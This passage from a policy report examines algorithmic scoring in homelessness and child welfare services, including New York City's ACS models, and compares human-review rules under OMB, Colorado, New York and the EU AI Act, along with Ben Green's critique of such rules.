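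Some communities were left with a tool that neither they nor its creators trusted. MDHI, the homelessness planning body for the Denver area, says in *How to Administer an Assessment for the Coordinated Entry Process* that it considers the VI-SPDAT racially inequitable. MDHI cannot change the wording of the questions, which OrgCode owns, so it trains staff to ask them more sensitively. Better interviewing may persuade more people to disclose an illness, but the questions still do not capture untreated illnesses.

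Even in Los Angeles, the researchers did not check whether answers to their rewritten questions predict harm. LAHSA was still using VI-SPDAT scores years after OrgCode withdrew its support for the tool.

### New York City's six algorithms

Critics of child welfare agencies often call them the "family regulation system" or "family policing" because they think the agencies do more to punish poor families than to support them. The ACLU audit uses the first term. The second appears in the title of Defector's *New York's Use Of AI For Family Policing* (2026), a highly critical account of the city's Administration for Children's Services (ACS).

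ACS began in 2018 with one predictive score, intended to identify children at high risk of severe harm. By August 2026 it had six algorithms. The agency says they need no public oversight because they only rank cases for staff to review and do not make final decisions.

If 1,000 families have open cases and reviewers have time for 100, the model's ranking largely determines which families get a second look, even though a person makes every decision after that. A wrongly chosen family faces extra scrutiny, and a child in danger further down the list may get no second look.

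An investigation by The Markup in May 2025 found that the model behind the original score used 279 variables and learned from cases in 2013 and 2014 that ended in severe harm to a child. Predicting severe harm has an advantage over predicting removal, as Allegheny does, because it is closer to what the agency wants to prevent. But the cases were more than a decade old by 2025, and several variables are open to the objections that Eubanks raised. They include the mother's age, the family's neighbourhood, how the family manages money and earlier contact with ACS, even if the agency found no abuse or neglect.

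One item records whether a parent is "unable/unwilling" to meet a child's basic needs. A mother who cannot afford food could therefore get the same entry as one who withholds it, although the first needs money and the second may need to be investigated.

Another variable is whether the parent was abused as a child. Davene Roseborough, whom Defector interviewed, entered foster care at eight and suffered physical and sexual abuse there until she left at 18. The city later took her son into foster care for five years. The model may or may not have scored her, but a variable like this can raise a parent's risk score because of harm she suffered in the state's care. Childhood abuse may still predict danger, so dropping the variable could make the model less accurate, and the city would have to decide how much accuracy to give up.

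ACS's own technical audit found "substantial variation across race/ethnic groups", which the agency put down partly to real differences between groups and partly to bias. Acknowledging some bias weakens any argument by the agency that the public does not need to examine the model. City law requires yearly disclosures about AI, but they do not explain in detail what data the algorithms were trained on or how caseworkers use them. Allegheny County published its list of variables and gave outside researchers its data, which is partly why its tool has attracted much more criticism. New York's original score had been in use for about seven years before reporters revealed what was in it.

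## Rules that require a human to make the decision

New York City's child welfare agency says its algorithms need no public oversight because staff make the final decisions. Several governments have laws or policies based on the same idea, which let public bodies use a score as long as a person reviews it. As of December 2026, however, few of these rules apply, and none of the main American ones requires county hotlines or local homelessness bodies to have a person review their scores.

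### The federal memorandum

The Office of Management and Budget sets management policy for the executive branch. Its *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) imposes extra duties on agencies that use "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects, among other things, someone's civil rights or access to housing. Agencies must ensure "human oversight, intervention, and accountability suitable for high-impact use cases" and train the staff who act on the output. When appropriate, they must also give the people affected access to "a timely human review and a chance to appeal".

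Agencies must also test the tool before using it, assess its impact, monitor it and collect public feedback. They had until April 3, 2026 to document these steps, and they must stop using a high-impact tool that does not comply. Small pilots are exempt, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive individual requirements.

A tool can still be high-impact when a person makes the decision, but the words "principal basis" leave room for argument. An agency could say that its decisions rest mainly on what the caller said and that the score is one input among many. That claim would be easier to defend for a score of 14 on Allegheny County's screening tool than for a high-risk notice.

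The memorandum's list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes access to public housing but not child welfare. The memorandum it replaced, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), presumed that tenant screening and risk assessments about "child protective actions" affected people's rights. The current list is not exhaustive, so the general definition of high-impact use would probably still cover a federal agency's scoring of families. Few federal agencies do child protection work, although the Bureau of Indian Affairs handles some cases on reservations.

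The definition of AI leaves out software that only follows rules people wrote, which would exclude the VI-SPDAT, but it includes even very simple models that learn from data, such as the AFST. Someone who misses out on a home because of a badly designed points system needs a review as much as someone a statistical model ranked too low.

### Why the federal rule stops short of the county

The memorandum covers AI that federal agencies, or others acting on their behalf, develop, use or acquire. OMB states that the memorandum does not create "rights or obligations for the public", and it excludes federal regulation of how other bodies use AI. Allegheny County's screeners work for the county under state law, so the memorandum does not apply to them.

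If HUD used a model to rank applicants for housing, the memorandum would apply. If a Continuum of Care used a HUD grant to rank the same people with the same model, the memorandum would not normally apply, because a grant recipient runs its own programme. To bind local bodies, a federal department would have to put the duty into a regulation or a grant condition. HUD used a regulation to make every community adopt a standardised assessment, but that regulation does not require anyone to check whether the result is right.

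The White House's executive order of November 13, 2025, *Fostering the Future for American Children and Families*, directs the Secretary of Health and Human Services to "expand States' use of technological solutions, including predictive analytics". Its stated purposes are to recruit and keep foster carers, match them with children and allocate federal money. The order does not mention hotline scores or human review. It binds the department but not the states, and creates no right that a family could enforce in court.

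The order also requires a yearly scorecard of how states perform, including how quickly they investigate reports and whether they reduce unnecessary entries into foster care. That could give states a reason to buy screening tools, although the order does not direct them to. In May 2026, the federal child welfare agency announced that it had modernised child welfare systems in the order's first 180 days (ACF, 2026).

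### Colorado and New York cut back their laws

Colorado, where two of the three randomised trials took place, passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it on May 14, 2026. The new law drops the old one's impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). It gives people the right to request "meaningful human review and reconsideration" after an adverse decision, and to correct false personal data, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* notes that the review is required only where it is commercially reasonable.

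These rights do not exist yet. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it. The law will apply to tools that "materially influence" a consequential decision, which is probably a lower threshold than OMB's "principal basis".

It is doubtful that the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* will help the people these services triage. It covers home leases and "essential government services and public benefits", so a housing queue might qualify, but someone who stays 300th on a list may never receive a decision to contest. A hotline investigation fits even less easily because it is not a benefit that anyone applies for, and it is unclear whether a county agency counts as a "deployer" under what is mainly a consumer protection law.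 Even if it does, the family could ask for a review only after the adverse decision, when an investigator may already have visited.

New York has twice passed a human review requirement for government and then removed it. The first law, signed in December 2024, barred state agencies and bodies acting for them from using automated decision systems without "meaningful human review" (Biometric Update, *New York governor signs legislation addressing AI, consumer data protection*). An amendment in February 2025 removed that requirement and the impact assessments (Byte Back, *New York LOADinG Act Amended*).

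New York legislators tried again that year. A version of their bill, *S. 7599-B*, defined meaningful human review as "review, oversight and control" by people who understand the tool's risks and limitations. The governor signed the final bill in December 2025, but a further amendment repealed its governance provisions two months later. *New York's LOADinG Act*, published by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, traces these changes and concludes that only the protections for workers lasted.

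Those protections now extend to counties and cities. Under the New York State Legislature's *A. 9487*, AI may not displace public employees or take over duties they currently perform. Counties and cities must also, where feasible, list the tools they use for employment decisions, but they need not list the tools they use to score families. New York City therefore could not hand its reviewers' existing duties to an algorithm, but state law does not specify how carefully reviewers must examine a case before agreeing with an algorithm.

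### The European rule and its new date

The European Union's AI Act is more specific about what a reviewer must be able to do. Article 14 requires builders to design high-risk systems so that they "can be effectively overseen by natural persons". Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to the tendency to over-rely on it, and "disregard, override or reverse the output". Article 26 requires organisations that use the system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority".

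EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lists the Act as in force, but these articles do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026. A July 2026 amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus, moved the date to December 2, 2027 for uses such as public benefits, because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. The amendment took effect on July 27, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. Systems already on the market before the new date need not comply until their design changes significantly, although the 2024 text gave public authorities until August 2030 at the latest.

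The Act's list of high-risk uses includes tools that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential assistance and services. A tool that ranks a European city's housing queue would probably count. The list does not name child protection, so a tool that scores child abuse hotline calls might fall outside Article 14.

### Green's case against relying on a person

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks such rules rest on a mistaken assumption. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and found three approaches. Some restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, some stress that staff may depart from the tool's advice, and others call for "meaningful" human involvement.

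The best-known example of the first approach is Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". An agency could try to avoid this restriction by having a clerk approve each result. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in 2023, when it ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

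Green argues that human oversight protects people only if the overseer can tell good advice from bad. The research he reviews suggests that people usually cannot. They follow wrong recommendations, override right ones and misjudge a tool's accuracy, and explanations do not reliably help. Requiring human oversight therefore leaves most of the tool's errors in place. It can also do harm by reassuring the public and making a faulty tool easier to adopt.

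Requiring a human to make the decision also shifts the blame to that person. Suppose a county buys a model that overstates the risk in families with old jail records, and tells the public that a person makes every decision. When a needless investigation goes badly, the county says the screener should have overridden the notice. But the screener did not choose the model, may not know which records it uses, and would have needed a supervisor's approval. Green has also pointed to workload, saying in Hindi's *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (2025) that overseers are often "on a tight schedule".

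Green instead proposes "institutional oversight". Before adopting a tool, an agency must justify using an algorithm for the decision and produce evidence that its planned form of human oversight will work. The public then reviews that case through a democratic process, which can refuse approval. At a hotline, the agency would have to defend its choice to predict removal and show that screeners can catch wrong scores, not just promise that they are free to override them.

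### How strong the argument is

Screeners in Allegheny County caught some of the wrong scores during the software fault, a finding Green acknowledges, so the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too sweeping there. But the screeners were worse at catching scores that were too high than too low, so his conclusion holds better for families facing a needless investigation than for the tool as a whole.

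Green's test also focuses on whether people correct the tool, but a tool can help by improving people's own judgement, as it may have done in the Colorado trial with hospital data. An agency that had to prove its staff could spot the tool's errors might fail and give up a tool that was helping.

A more practical objection is that the old process never had to pass such a test. If a county must prove its case for a model but can keep using an unexamined checklist or instinct, the rule favours the older method. Applying the same standard to every method would remove that bias, but small counties might not be able to afford the studies unless they shared them. Public hearings are also limited, because parents under investigation are among the people least likely to speak at them.

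Approving a tool also does not protect individuals from errors in their own cases. If a clerk's mistake raises a child's score, the family needs someone to review its file, even if the agency had good reasons to adopt the model. A right to review guards against bad individual decisions better than Green's proposal does, though his proposal is the better safeguard against a bad system. An agency can have both, and his proposal allows human review where there is evidence that it works.

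### What an oversight rule could specify

A rule could require much more than having a person make the decision. The table shows five things it could require and how far two existing rules go. Of the two, only OMB's memorandum applies now, and it covers only federal agencies.

| Element | OMB memorandum (in force) | EU AI Act (from December 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| Information the model lacks | Not specified | Not specified, though the reviewer must understand the tool's limits |
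| Authority and time to override | "Intervention" in general terms; no time set | Authority required; no time set |
| Feedback on outcomes | Agency monitors the tool; no feedback to the worker | Builder monitors the tool; no feedback to the worker |
| Log of overrides | Not specified | System keeps automatic logs, but not necessarily of what the worker decided |
| Test before use | Required for the tool | Required for the tool |

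Colorado's right to correct false data will give workers a little of the information they need to review a model's score, if the person affected knows what to correct. A fuller version would give workers facts from outside the model, such as the caller's account or a caseworker's knowledge of a client, and a list of what the model has already counted. Without the list, a screener may count a jail record against a family when it has already raised the family's score.

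Reviewers also need enough time for their review to be "meaningful," but no rule described here sets a minimum. A limit on cases per reviewer would be easy to check, as would the approvals an agency requires for overrides. A rule could at least require an agency such as Allegheny County to justify making one kind of override harder than the other.

Feedback would have to include needless investigations, because screeners now tend to hear only about disasters. A log is the cheapest element, but it should cover decisions that followed the score as well as overrides, so that the two can be compared. An agency could also record the worker's view before the score appears, to show how often workers change their minds after seeing it. That might have a drawback, since teams in the trial that found less harm saw the score before they deliberated.

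Both rules require a test of the tool, but neither expressly requires the evidence Green wants, which is a test of the worker and the tool together. Such a test could be small. An agency could give staff 200 old referrals with high-risk notices, 40 of them wrong because testers altered the records behind the score. If staff override 24 of the 40 wrong notices (60%) and 16 of the 160 right ones (10%), their selectivity is 50 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 16 points. At half an hour per referral, the test would take 100 hours of staff time. It would measure how well staff catch the kind of error the testers planted, but not how well they catch any exaggeration in the county's genuine records.
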